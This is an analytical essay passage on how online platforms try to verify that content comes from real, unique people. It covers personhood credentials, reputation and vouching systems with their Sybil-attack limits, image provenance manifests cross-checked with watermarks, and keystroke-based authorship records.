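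The weak point is how the document reaches the issuer. Checking uploaded images now proves little, because AI can generate photorealistic pictures of identity documents and selfies of someone holding one. Documents are also an imperfect way to count people, since someone with two nationalities may have two genuine passports. A private credential of this kind still depends on the state, which decides who has papers.

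Biometrics are better for checking that each person is counted only once. World's Orb photographs a person's face and irises. World converts the iris pattern into a code and confirms that it hasn't verified the same iris before. This works for people without identity documents. But each new person must be compared with everyone verified earlier, so some record derived from every iris has to be kept, however well World encrypts it. Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Roberts, 2026) describes cryptography that avoids a central database of individuals and prevents the company from reading the encrypted records. Even so, nobody can replace an iris after a leak, some people can't provide an iris scan, and regulators in several countries have acted against World's scans.

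Hardware is the weakest evidence of the three. A phone or security key can prove that it is a genuine product and that it holds a particular secret, but this does not show that a person is using it. Nor does it distinguish one person from another, because the restaurant owner can buy five phones. DiResta sees a different use for it, which is to tie a software agent to the person whose device authorised it. The person can then withdraw that authority if they lose the device. (Some systems instead ask existing members to vouch for new ones, which is closer to reputation.)

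### Once, on suspicion or at each use

Enrolment shows that a person was present at the time, but it is weak evidence of who is using the account a year later. Current systems differ mainly in how often they repeat the check.

World ID is usually a one-time proof. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). People had used the ID more than 450 million times, according to a World press release on Business Wire. That April, Tinder extended a pilot from Japan to the United States so that people there could earn a badge showing that a real person is behind their profile.

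World ID accepts evidence of quite different strengths. A user can take a selfie, submit a government document or have their iris scanned at an Orb, and each company decides which of these it requires. A selfie is much weaker evidence than an iris scan when the aim is to show that a person isn't also running dozens of other profiles. Someone who sees "verified" on a profile would need to know which check the company required.

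Reddit checks accounts only when something looks wrong. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted automated accounts get an [App] label. In Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman says that an account that seems "fishy" will have to show that a person is behind it only in "rare" cases. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists unusually fast posting as one sign. The first methods were Face ID and passkeys, which are key pairs that a user's device makes for one site, and Reddit was considering World ID. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Even rare checks could affect many accounts, since Reddit already removed about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day.

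X introduced a similar check in October 2026, after removing 42,000 chatbot accounts in July (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). If its systems flag an account for what the company calls "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026), the user may now have to pass a liveness check, which tests that a living person is present at that moment. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the options: a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID, and soon a wave of the hand in front of the camera.

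These checks establish much less than a personhood credential does. Face ID shows an app that a face matched the one stored on that phone, but not whose face it was. A passkey proves control of a device or a cloud account. Neither, by itself, would reveal that the same person had unlocked another account five minutes earlier. The restaurant owner could pass these checks for all forty accounts in an afternoon, though repeating them for forty thousand would be tedious. A program that posts at a human pace may never face a check, and readers can't easily tell which accounts the platform has checked.

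A company can compare a new face scan with an earlier one to check that an account is still used by the same person. FACEIT, a platform for competitive video games, asks suspicious players to scan their faces again. According to its *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*, the player has to be the person who originally verified the account, a rule meant to catch people who buy verified profiles. Google uses a selfie video to confirm that a user is real and has not broken its policies, and anyone it can't verify after two attempts has to wait 30 days, according to its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes matching a selfie with photographs on the user's profile, which tests who the person is as well as whether one is present.

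A check at each use makes the most sense for live video, where a fake face can do harm within minutes. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Zoom (2026) announced on 17 April that it would add World ID to its meetings, and the feature became generally available to business customers on 18 October.

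*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how World checks participants in Zoom calls. A participant who has visited an Orb takes a selfie in World's app. Software compares the selfie with frames from the Zoom video and with the Orb's signed image, which is stored on the participant's phone. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video tile. World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices so that employees can enrol there.

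But by default, one check keeps the badge active on that Zoom account for 24 hours, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. With the longer setting, the badge on a Friday call may reflect a match from three weeks before, which makes it closer to a one-time proof. Zoom also lets a host require the check in a waiting room or request one during a call, which would be wise before approving a payment like Arup's.

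Roberts writes that the badge also signals that participants are who they claim to be, but the image comparison doesn't show that. It connects the face on the screen with the face that the Orb photographed by matching three images, none of which contains a name. The name on the tile comes from the Zoom account. A company that runs its own accounts can reasonably connect that name to the face, but an outsider on the call has to trust that the company has done so.

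Sign-ups and partnerships show that companies want something of this kind, but not that it reduces fraud or fake accounts. Some of the commercial interest also comes from companies with ties to World's investors. Torpey notes that Pantera Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital, which had both bought World's cryptocurrency, were connected with early users of the Zoom badge. The public seems less keen on using credentials on social media, where fake voices are most common. In a survey that DiResta conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only about a quarter of respondents were willing to use them there, compared with more than three-quarters for financial or medical services.

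### A cap on accounts

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site that adopts personhood credentials can cap the number of accounts each person holds but will still contain machine-written posts and software-operated accounts. Someone could have an AI agent run a romance scam through their one verified dating profile, or post AI-made disinformation from a single verified account. Adler and colleagues expect both to do less harm than they would with many accounts, because the scammer could court fewer people at once and no crowd of apparent strangers would repeat the disinformation.

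They also concede that a site that forbids people from handing their accounts over to AI will struggle to enforce the rule, since the handover can happen after sign-up. The site would have to look for indirect signs, such as an account that is active at all hours. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit similarly separates the question of who holds an account from the question of who writes its content. Its checks concern whether accounts represent real people, while individual communities set their own standards for AI-generated content.

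The cap does much more to protect a restaurant's average rating than to help someone reading Quince's review. One person could previously post forty glowing reviews in an afternoon, but the owner would now need about eight people with five credentials each, or enough rented credentials. Someone reading a single review learns that its account belongs to a person who holds a limited number of accounts, but Quince may still have used a chatbot to write the review.

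Adler and colleagues would still let people use agents, and propose that people be able to back an agent with their credential. On a marketplace, a buyer's software could then show that it acts for a real person, and the marketplace could stop that person from using agents if the software cheated. Adler and colleagues expect agents without such backing to attract suspicion, because people with honest agents would have a reason to back them. They acknowledge that people who choose not to obtain a credential could face similar suspicion, and that readers may discount their writing for that reason alone.

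### Why not ask for a name?

A site that wants to hold people responsible could require their legal identities. Facebook has long had a real-name policy, and in 2024 two Chinese government agencies proposed a national system for linking online activity to legal identities. The argument for names is strongest when something has gone wrong. If Quince invented the dinner, a legal name would let the restaurant sue.

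Supporters of personhood credentials reply that most sites don't need to know this much. A review site has to count its reviewers and keep out those it has banned, and the nullifier lets it do both. In Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Huffman describes Reddit's aim as confirming "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Reddit prefers outside services that don't reveal the user's identity to Reddit or the user's Reddit activity to the service. It regards government ID as a last resort, although age-verification laws in some places may require it.

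Requiring names can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. DiResta gives the example of an activist under an authoritarian government who needs to show that she is human but would be in danger if she revealed her identity. A site that collects identity documents also has to store or process sensitive data, which thieves may want. The names it collects may still be unreliable, because a careless website will accept the same AI-generated documents that a careless issuer accepts.

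The reply is convincing for ratings, petitions and forums, where the main problem is one person posing as many. It doesn't cover every case, and neither Adler and colleagues nor DiResta claims that it does. DiResta thinks banking, health and legal services should demand stronger proof of specific facts about a person. People sign contracts with Estonia's national identity card, which was never meant to hide which cardholder is acting. Adler and colleagues note that suing the person behind an AI agent requires knowing who that person is, which a personhood credential alone can't establish. The review site could permanently ban Quince for reviewing a dinner that never happened, but it couldn't give the restaurant Quince's name.

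## The case for trusting sources with a record

A restaurant can't sue Quince, a reviewer whose real name nobody knows. But Quince has gained regular readers over six years of reviews, and could lose them by making up a single dinner. People who favour reputation would rather rely on that risk than on a signature or a credential.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can tell from a file who wrote it. Quince could have typed a review or pasted the same words from a chatbot. But other people may know something about what happened beforehand. A friend may have heard Quince complain about the lamb at the table, or an editor may have read two drafts and argued about the ending. Regular readers know how Quince usually writes, and they can ask what came with the meat. None of this is proof, but it is evidence about how the review was written, and a camera or an iris scanner can't collect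 it.

Several defenders of this view run communities and have to decide what to let in. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, also built Vouch, a system for deciding who may contribute to a software project. He writes in its documentation (2026) that the effort of understanding a project's code used to keep out most unqualified people, but AI tools have removed that filter, so he wants trusted members to say explicitly whom they trust. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities and moderates the Reddit forum AskHistorians, argues for human judgement in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). The journalist Lance Ulanoff trusts Carl Bovis's bird photographs for much the same reason.

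None of this requires real names. As Ford and Strauss (2008) argued, online accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. Quince can keep using a pseudonym as long as abandoning it would mean a substantial loss.

### Reputation as a bond

Quince's reputation works like a bond, such as money that a builder deposits and the client keeps if the work is bad. The size of Quince's bond can be estimated.

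Suppose the account brings Quince a benefit worth r each month, in free meals, influence or simple pleasure. Benefits in the future count for less than benefits now. The discount factor, d, is the weight that Quince gives to a benefit one month away, and it also allows for the chance that Quince will give up reviewing. The account's standing is worth the sum of everything it will bring in from next month on:

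V = dr + d²r + d³r + … = dr/(1 − d)

If r is $20 and d is 0.99, V is $1,980.

A restaurant now offers to pay Quince for praising a dinner that never took place. Let p be the chance that readers find out, and suppose that exposure would destroy the account's standing. Quince's expected loss is pV, so a gain of G will not tempt Quince if

G < pV

With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, pV is $198. Quince would turn down $150, but someone who cared only about the money would take the risk for $300.

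A long record of good behaviour gives little protection when a source can gain enough by cheating. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) objects to relying on past behaviour because false identities can behave well at first and attack later, and the damage can far exceed what they contributed. For example, a computer could store another user's backups and then delete them.

Exposure is the weakest part of the bond when the deception is about authorship. Diners can check a review of the lamb by ordering it, but they have no similar way to check whether a chatbot wrote the review. If Quince runs each draft through a detector first, p might be one in a hundred, and the bond would then deter only deceptions that gain less than $19.80. The bond also depends on readers caring whether reviewers use chatbots. If a site's members don't care, Quince loses nothing by using a chatbot, and a good record there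 is hardly evidence of who wrote the reviews.

The calculation so far assumes that Quince can't replace the account. If somebody sells accounts of equal standing for $50, Quince would sooner pay that than lose $1,980, so the most that exposure can cost is

min(V, 50) = 50

Six years of reviews are now worth no more as a bond than a $50 deposit. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the threat of losing them deters only cheating that would gain less than $5.

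An account with no record may be free, but it has less standing than an established one. If new reviewers get no benefits for their first year, starting again costs Quince about $225 in lost benefits at the same discount factor. A waiting period therefore restores some of the penalty, though honest newcomers also have to wait.

### How trust passes from one member to another

Most readers have never heard of Quince and need somebody else's opinion. In *Reputation*, De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés distinguish personal reputation systems, which score members from one user's point of view, from global systems, which give each member a single score for all users. No user can evaluate all the others, so personal systems often rely on the judgements of people the user already trusts.

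EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, uses the same kind of borrowing to calculate global scores. Each member has one unit of trust and divides it among the others according to how past dealings went. C is the table of these shares, and C′ is the same table turned on its side, so that each row shows what one member receives. The list t contains everyone's scores, which add up to 1. The list u shows where trust starts, and a is the fraction that returns there in each round:

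t = (1 − a)C′t + au

A member's score depends on the scores of those who trust that member, so the computer starts with u and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

Suppose a small review site has four accounts. The site's owners personally know Medlar, a moderator, and make Medlar the only starting point. Medlar gives all its trust to Quince. Quince gives three-quarters to Medlar and a quarter to Damson, who once wrote a useful review. Damson and Sloe belong to the restaurant owner and give all their trust to each other.

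When *a* is 0.2 and Medlar starts with a score of 1, Medlar has 0.2 and Quince has 0.8 after one round. After two rounds, Medlar has 0.68, Quince has 0.16, and Damson has 0.16. The scores eventually settle at the values in the first column below.

| Account | Trust starts with Medlar | Trust starts with Medlar, and Quince stops trusting Damson | Trust starts equally with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
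| Medlar | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Quince | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Damson | 0.17 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sloe | 0.14 | 0 | 0.33 |

The starting point matters because the owner's two accounts never pass trust to anyone else through their ratings. If a were zero, Quince's small share for Damson would eventually move all the site's trust to those two accounts, and the only scores that fit the equation would be a half each for Damson and Sloe and nothing for the others. Returning a fifth of all trust to Medlar in each round limits this. The owner's accounts together hold (1 − a)/a times what outsiders give them, or 0.31 here. If the owner added 38 accounts that trusted only one another, that total would be split among more accounts but would not grow. But if every account received an equal share of the starting trust, the owner's forty accounts would hold 95% of the site's trust even if nobody else trusted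 them.

False accounts can still help their owner when the starting points are fixed. EigenTrust treats a member who trusts nobody as trusting the starting points, so Damson alone would score 0.08. Inventing Sloe more than doubles that score. The owner can also earn more trust from Quince by posting a few more useful reviews, which a chatbot could write.

BrightID uses a network of this kind to judge whether an account belongs to a unique person. According to DiResta, it analyses the connections in an anonymous social graph, a map of who is linked to whom without their names. It needs no identity documents, biometrics or central store of personal data, and DiResta considers vouching and social-graph methods the most private way to prove personhood. They may work within a bounded community, but DiResta doubts that they scale well and notes that they can shut out isolated people. The four accounts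 show why scale is a problem. Someone who owns false accounts can link them to each other without effort, so the result depends on how carefully strangers like Quince choose their links, and in a large network somebody will be careless.

### What cheap identities rule out

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that a community of strangers can't expel one owner's false accounts without a central authority to verify who is who, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

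Douceur considered computers that know one another only through messages on a shared network. The model favours the defenders because messages always arrive and nobody can break the cryptography. Without an authority, two identities can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can therefore pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and pass as any number.

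Vouching doesn't stop one person from running many accounts. Suppose a site admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch. If q is three, the owner of forty accounts needs only three inside to admit the other thirty-seven. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with no spare resources can present a different identity to each group of q honest members. With 1,000 honest members and q set at ten, the attacker could get 100 identities accepted. To prevent this, members would need to have nearly equal resources, test all newcomers simultaneously, and require vouches from more members than there are dishonest participants in the whole system.

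Douceur's proof assumes that members have no direct physical knowledge of one another. Quince's dinner companion has such knowledge, and Douceur notes that establishing people's identities online generally depends on some meeting in the physical world. His result is therefore a much bigger problem for a website full of strangers than for a club. Having a central authority isn't enough to solve it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but points out that he offers no method of ensuring that each participant gets exactly one identity. Issuers of personhood credentials face the same difficulty when they enrol people.

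Even a community that tolerates multiple identities has to decide how to treat new ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which many players repeatedly meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Players take part for a limited time, can change their names whenever they like and occasionally make mistakes. Other players therefore can't tell a newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names. Established players make newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a record, because otherwise cheats could escape punishment by changing names.

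Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement in this game can sustain significantly more cooperation than dues-paying does. The result depends on people making occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, a community could welcome every newcomer and threaten to stop after the first betrayal, but with them, an accidental betrayal would soon force it to carry out that threat. Quince's year without benefits is a form of dues. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, covers two remedies, charging for identifiers and having people commit to one. A personhood credential comes close to the second, since a site can refuse a banned member's next account.

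Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, instead asked which methods of calculating scores prevent anyone from gaining by inventing accounts. They considered static networks, where the ratings among honest members stay fixed, and found that no symmetric method prevents it. Jonathan Traupman explains that a method is symmetric if its scores stay the same when the members are relabelled. The restaurant owner can defeat such a method by copying the whole network, replacing each member with a false account and keeping the same ratings between them. The copy of the most trusted member will score as highly as the original, because only the label differs.

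EigenTrust is not symmetric when it starts from Medlar, yet Damson still gained from inventing Sloe. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric methods, based on paths or flows of trust, resist false accounts. In a flow-based method, trust is like water flowing out from Medlar through pipes, each as wide as the rating it represents. However many accounts the owner adds behind Damson, no more water can reach Damson than Quince's pipe lets through. A site using such a method has to choose where trust starts, and a reader who distrusts Medlar has little reason to accept the scores.

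De Filippi and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to award reputation only for contributions that are hard to fake and that others have checked. Building reputation on forty accounts then takes forty times as much work as building it on one, and splitting the work gains nothing. In a published comment on their article, Martin Florian objects that they should have discussed the limits found by Douceur and by Cheng and Friedman. In practice, the defence also depends on contributions taking a lot of effort, and it no longer takes much effort to produce a plausible restaurant review.

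### Vouching for programmers

Open-source software projects publish their code and have traditionally let anyone propose changes for maintainers to review. AI can now generate a proposal in seconds, but somebody still has to read it. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column on how projects have restricted contributions, describes the effect on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl had paid for reports of security flaws since 2019, so a stranger who sent in a flaw invented by a chatbot might collect a reward and had no reputation to lose. The share of reports that were genuine fell from more than 15% in the early years to less than 5% from 2025 onward, and the project ended the payments on 31 January 2026.

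Hashimoto created Vouch five days later, and Willison (2026) wrote about it in *Vouch* on 7 February. When a maintainer types "vouch" under a newcomer's post, the software adds the newcomer to a text file, and an automatic check then lets that person's proposals through. A project can have the software close everyone else's proposals, and a maintainer can "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides whom to vouch for and on what grounds.

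Contributors can lose access to a project that uses Vouch, but little else is at stake. The list has no field for who vouched for them, and the software does not penalize a maintainer who vouched badly.

Projects can also read one another's lists, so a contributor whom one project trusts may be admitted automatically elsewhere. A developer who posts as rosslazer built an index that combines the lists and gives more weight to projects with more stars, GitHub's measure of popularity (rosslazer, *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*). Sharing lists spares good contributors from starting again at every project, but it also means one careless maintainer can get a contributor into several projects, much as Quince did for Damson.

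Hashimoto called Vouch experimental in February. In September, *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) still listed Ghostty as accepting code only from vouched contributors. This suggests the maintainers find the system worth the trouble, though it doesn't show how much bad code Vouch kept out or how many capable people gave up on contributing. Other projects have gone further. Ladybird stopped accepting public proposals altogether, but its own maintainers use AI coding agents extensively, so they are evidently concerned with who takes responsibility for the code rather than whether a person typed it.

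GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, now also gives weight to records. According to Chiang, it let maintainers cap each outsider's open proposals from 17 June, and on 28 October it added automatic exemptions for accounts that are old enough or have had enough changes accepted. Chiang thinks such measures reduce the volume of bad submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. The malicious versions in two attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that people already trusted. The attacker behind xz had spent years earning that trust and evidently valued the attack more than the reputation. Shai-Hulud spread through stolen access, and the risk of damaging an account's reputation doesn't deter a thief who has no stake in it.

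A good record is also weaker evidence about any single piece of work than it used to be. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) notes that a well-known contributor may submit mostly AI-written code, while a newcomer may have carefully checked everything an agent produced. Reviewers seem to have adjusted to this. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 57.5% said the expertise of the person prompting the AI affected their initial trust in AI-written code, while 32.3% chose the reputation of the AI tool. But a contributor's familiarity with the relevant part of the project counted for less than it did with human-written code. 82 respondents chose it only for human-written code, and 19 chose it only for AI-written code.

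A newcomer's behavior during the review matters more than their profile. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) rated ten signs that AI-assisted code from a newcomer deserved attention. The strongest were things the newcomer did in that review, such as explaining the change, showing test results and responding to comments. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) similarly proposes asking for small signs of engagement before a maintainer spends time on a submission. Readers could test Quince the same way, with questions about the meal. The answers would show whether Quince knows the restaurant, unless Quince used a chatbot to write them too.

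### Endorsing scientists

Scientists have used a similar system for much longer. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, asks established authors to endorse newcomers. Until January 2026, most first-time submitters needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January, new submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their own field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage unskilled people from "sending some rubbish to arXiv", much of it AI-generated.

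According to *Math Endorsement*, an author in mathematics may still qualify automatically with both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted earlier. The co-author has in effect already vouched for them. Other newcomers need an endorser who knows them or has seen their paper. Endorsers check that the work belongs in the field and do not review it for correctness. An endorser's decisions stay private, so a bad one won't embarrass them publicly, but arXiv can suspend their right to endorse.

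Authors themselves risk more. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors are responsible for any errors or misleading content that AI puts in their papers, as 404 Media reported. Authors who submit unchecked AI output are suspended for a year. If access were worth $20 a month, a year without it would cost the same $225 as Quince's year of dues, but it must be worth far more to a physicist whose field reads arXiv every morning. However, CERN Courier (2026) reports that the rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist. An author who had a model write the whole paper and then checked every reference would leave no such evidence. Because arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool, the rule holds them responsible for a paper without showing that they wrote it.

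Submissions to arXiv have risen despite endorsement. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The figure might have been higher without the new rule, so the increase doesn't show that endorsement failed. But Boboris also describes a sharp rise in the number of papers each author submits, which endorsement seems unable to prevent because an endorser vets an author only once per field. On 1 October, arXiv limited how often anyone could submit, but submissions that month still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

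### Moderators who read the answers

On AskHistorians, a Reddit forum for questions about history, volunteer moderators judge each answer as well as the person who wrote it. They remove every reply that is not thorough, including jokes, bare links and advice to search Google. Gilbert explains that this gives experts time to write. Reddit promotes posts that gather votes early, so a quick answer would otherwise crowd out a good one. The same reasoning applies to AI-generated answers, which the moderators have had to deal with since late 2022. They used to assess only whether a writer knew the subject, but now they also have to assess whether the writer is a person.

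Gilbert cites an estimate that AI generates about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteer moderation as one reason for the difference. That is plausible, but people also use LinkedIn for different reasons, such as promoting themselves and their employers, and may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them there. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to moderators.

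Gilbert acknowledges that the team sometimes bans real people as bots or wrongly accuses them of using AI, and that some leave for good even though they can appeal. Ordinary members make the same mistake, often about people with real expertise and especially about those who learned English as a second language. The moderators remove public accusations, including one against a famous historian who had taken part in the forum for years.

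## Whether a verified signer composed the content

Moderators on AskHistorians sometimes accuse the wrong people because they can't be sure from an account or a finished answer who composed the answer. Signatures and credentials don't show this either. If Quince pastes in a chatbot's review, the personhood credential, the signature on the text and the six years of earlier reviews are all as genuine as if Quince had composed the review.

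A key holder can sign any content, including content they did not compose. Relaying content in this way involves no attack on the cryptography and no rented credential. It is harder to deal with than forgery because there is no fault to repair.

A signed photograph shows that light reached a camera's sensor, but that light can come from a screen. The restaurant owner could generate a picture of a lamb shank, display it on a monitor and photograph the monitor with a phone that signs its photos. The manifest would correctly record that the phone's camera took the photograph.

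*Signing Right Away* addresses a related weakness in ordinary signing software, which can attest only that it received certain pixels. Someone who tampers with the hardware could feed it pixels that never came through the lens. Encrypting and authenticating the connection between the sensor and the processor prevents this but doesn't control what someone puts in front of the lens. *Origin Lens* (2026), which describes a phone app for checking pictures, lists screen capture, or the "analog hole", as an open problem. A copy made from a screen lacks the original's manifest, so the app has to rely on watermarks and clues in the metadata. If a signing camera makes the copy, the app will find a new, valid manifest.

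### Valid manifests on machine-made pictures

A forger often doesn't need a camera. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Alexander Nemecek and three co-authors produced pictures whose manifests describe an ordinary edit while a watermark in the pixels marks them as AI output. Both checks succeed because software that verifies manifests doesn't check for watermarks, and watermark detectors don't read manifests.

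The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and switched off the model's own watermark. They then used Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta, to hide a 256-bit code in each image. A detector reads 256 bits from an image and counts how many match the code. An unmarked image should match about half by chance, so the researchers set the threshold at three-quarters, or 192 bits. If the bits were random, 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above the average, so false alarms should almost never happen.

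Each image appeared in four versions: with neither watermark nor manifest, with the watermark alone, with the watermark and an honest manifest, and with the watermark and a misleading manifest. The honest manifest listed Stable Diffusion as the creator and a trained algorithm as the source. The misleading one recorded an edit in a program called PhotoEditor and left out the source field. The researchers signed both with the same key. They made three more versions by compressing the watermarked image, cropping it or simulating a screenshot of it before attaching the misleading manifest. With 500 images in each of the seven versions, the test set had 3,500 images.

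The misleading manifests record only an edit and omit where the picture came from, which the standard allows. Nemecek and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe the manifests as asserting human authorship, but the omission is enough to mislead. When the researchers submitted one of these files to the public Content Credentials checking site, it presented the picture as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued their own. A certificate from the trust list would have removed that warning.

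Their remedy is to run both checks and compare the results.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What the checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| No | Yes | An AI tool probably produced it |
| Yes | No | Only the manifest's own account is available |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it does not mention AI | Yes | The two conflict |

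The cross-check sorted all 3,500 images correctly. Even the worst-affected cropped image matched 90% of the code. The perfect score mostly reflects a strong watermark that the researchers added themselves. The test included no real photographs and did not cover the third row of the table, where an honest photographer's signed picture would fall.

An AI picture with a valid manifest and no detectable watermark also falls in that row, and the cross-check cannot distinguish it from the honest photograph. Such pictures would be common. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators, as well as work showing that attackers can remove many kinds of invisible watermark. They consider this failure arguably more dangerous than the conflict they set out to detect, because nothing contradicts the manifest. The restaurant owner's photograph of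 a monitor would also pass unless the watermark survived being displayed and photographed. The simulated screenshot involved only shrinking, compressing and enlarging a file, so it is weak evidence that a watermark would survive that process.

The cross-check could also cast doubt on a genuine photograph. Suppose Quince removes a stray napkin from one, using an AI tool that watermarks everything it produces. If the manifest doesn't mention the tool, the check reports a conflict, even though the lamb in the photograph was real. The conflict is a good reason to ask Quince what happened, but it doesn't establish that a machine made the picture.

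Checking sites should still adopt the idea, since both detectors already exist and the sites would only need to compare their results. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for a watermark before they issue a manifest. That would stop an editing program from certifying an AI picture as somebody's edit, at least when the program can read the watermark.

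### Recording how someone writes

Text watermarks are too fragile for this kind of cross-check to help much with Quince's review. Several companies and researchers have therefore turned from examining the finished text to recording how it is written. Their programs log when a writer presses and releases each key, how long they pause, and what they delete, insert, move or paste.

Grammarly Authorship, a commercial tool, sorts a document's text by whether the writer typed it, pasted it or generated it with AI. The AI-detection company GPTZero has a browser extension that replays the writing of a Google Docs document and analyses the typing. A 600-word block that appears all at once was not typed at that moment, but it might still be the writer's own work, since people draft in one program and paste into another.

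A reader who sees a report from such a tool has to trust the company that produced it. Condrey (2026) objects in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* that GPTZero's analysis is proprietary and that nobody else can reproduce it. The paper proposes an internet standard for records of the writing process that anyone could check. Condrey works for WritersLogic, which builds tools in this field.

Under the proposal, the writing program makes a checkpoint every 30 seconds by default. Let Dᵢ be the text at checkpoint i, Tᵢ the timing of the keystrokes since the last checkpoint, and Wᵢ the result of a deliberately slow calculation. In simplified form, the program computes

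cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(Dᵢ), Tᵢ, Wᵢ)

Each code depends on the one before, so nobody can later change, drop or reorder a checkpoint without spoiling every code that follows. The slow calculation starts from the previous code and the latest timings. It has to run step by step and uses a lot of memory, so a forger can't speed it up much with special hardware or prepare many checkpoints in parallel. An hour of work on Quince's review would produce 120 checkpoints, and faking them should also take close to an hour. At the end, the program signs the whole chain. The site receives hashes of the drafts, so it can check the record without reading Quince's abandoned sentences.

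The person operating the recorder is also the person who might cheat, so Condrey treats the author as the main adversary. The weakest version of the scheme keeps the signing key in ordinary software, which the author can alter, while stronger versions keep it in a security chip. But even a perfect chip records only what happens on that device, so Quince could still retype a chatbot's review from a phone beside the keyboard. Condrey calls this a retype attack. It takes as long as typing the text, but Condrey concedes that it remains worthwhile for short documents, which include restaurant reviews.

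The proposal also has little official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. An earlier version, *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026), expired in August after six months without a revision, and the later draft was due to expire on 26 September.

### Composing and copying at the keyboard

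Keystroke evidence can show that a signer composed the text only if people type differently when composing than when copying. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026), Condrey argues that many existing tests don't address this difference. They check for the irregular rhythm of human typing, which is also present when someone retypes a chatbot's essay. Condrey wants vendors to tell their customers that such technology "detects bots, not ghostwriters".

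There are reasons to expect a difference. People who compose stop to plan, type in bursts about a clause long, and go back to change what they have written. A copyist has nothing to plan. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), Condrey tries to measure this by giving each word a difficulty score, based for example on how surprising it is after the words before it. The measure is a rank correlation:

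ρ = correlation(difficulty of each word, pause before it)

The correlation between pause length and word difficulty would be 1 if the longest pauses always came before the hardest words, and about 0 if the two were unrelated. Condrey reports values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The proposed standard would flag a record below 0.2 for closer scrutiny.

Those ranges are probably closer than they look. They come from different datasets, where different people did different tasks, so some of the gap may be unrelated to composing. Condrey also puts the distance between the two groups at 1.82 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would misclassify about 18% of each.

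Condrey also tested a classifier on keystrokes from 4,971 writers. Given a genuine session and a copied or forged one, it would rank the genuine one higher 83% of the time. But the two most useful signals were how much the timings varied and how closely each timing resembled the one before it. Software can calculate both without knowing what the words mean, so the result only modestly supports Condrey's main argument that composing is hard to fake because the pauses depend on the content.

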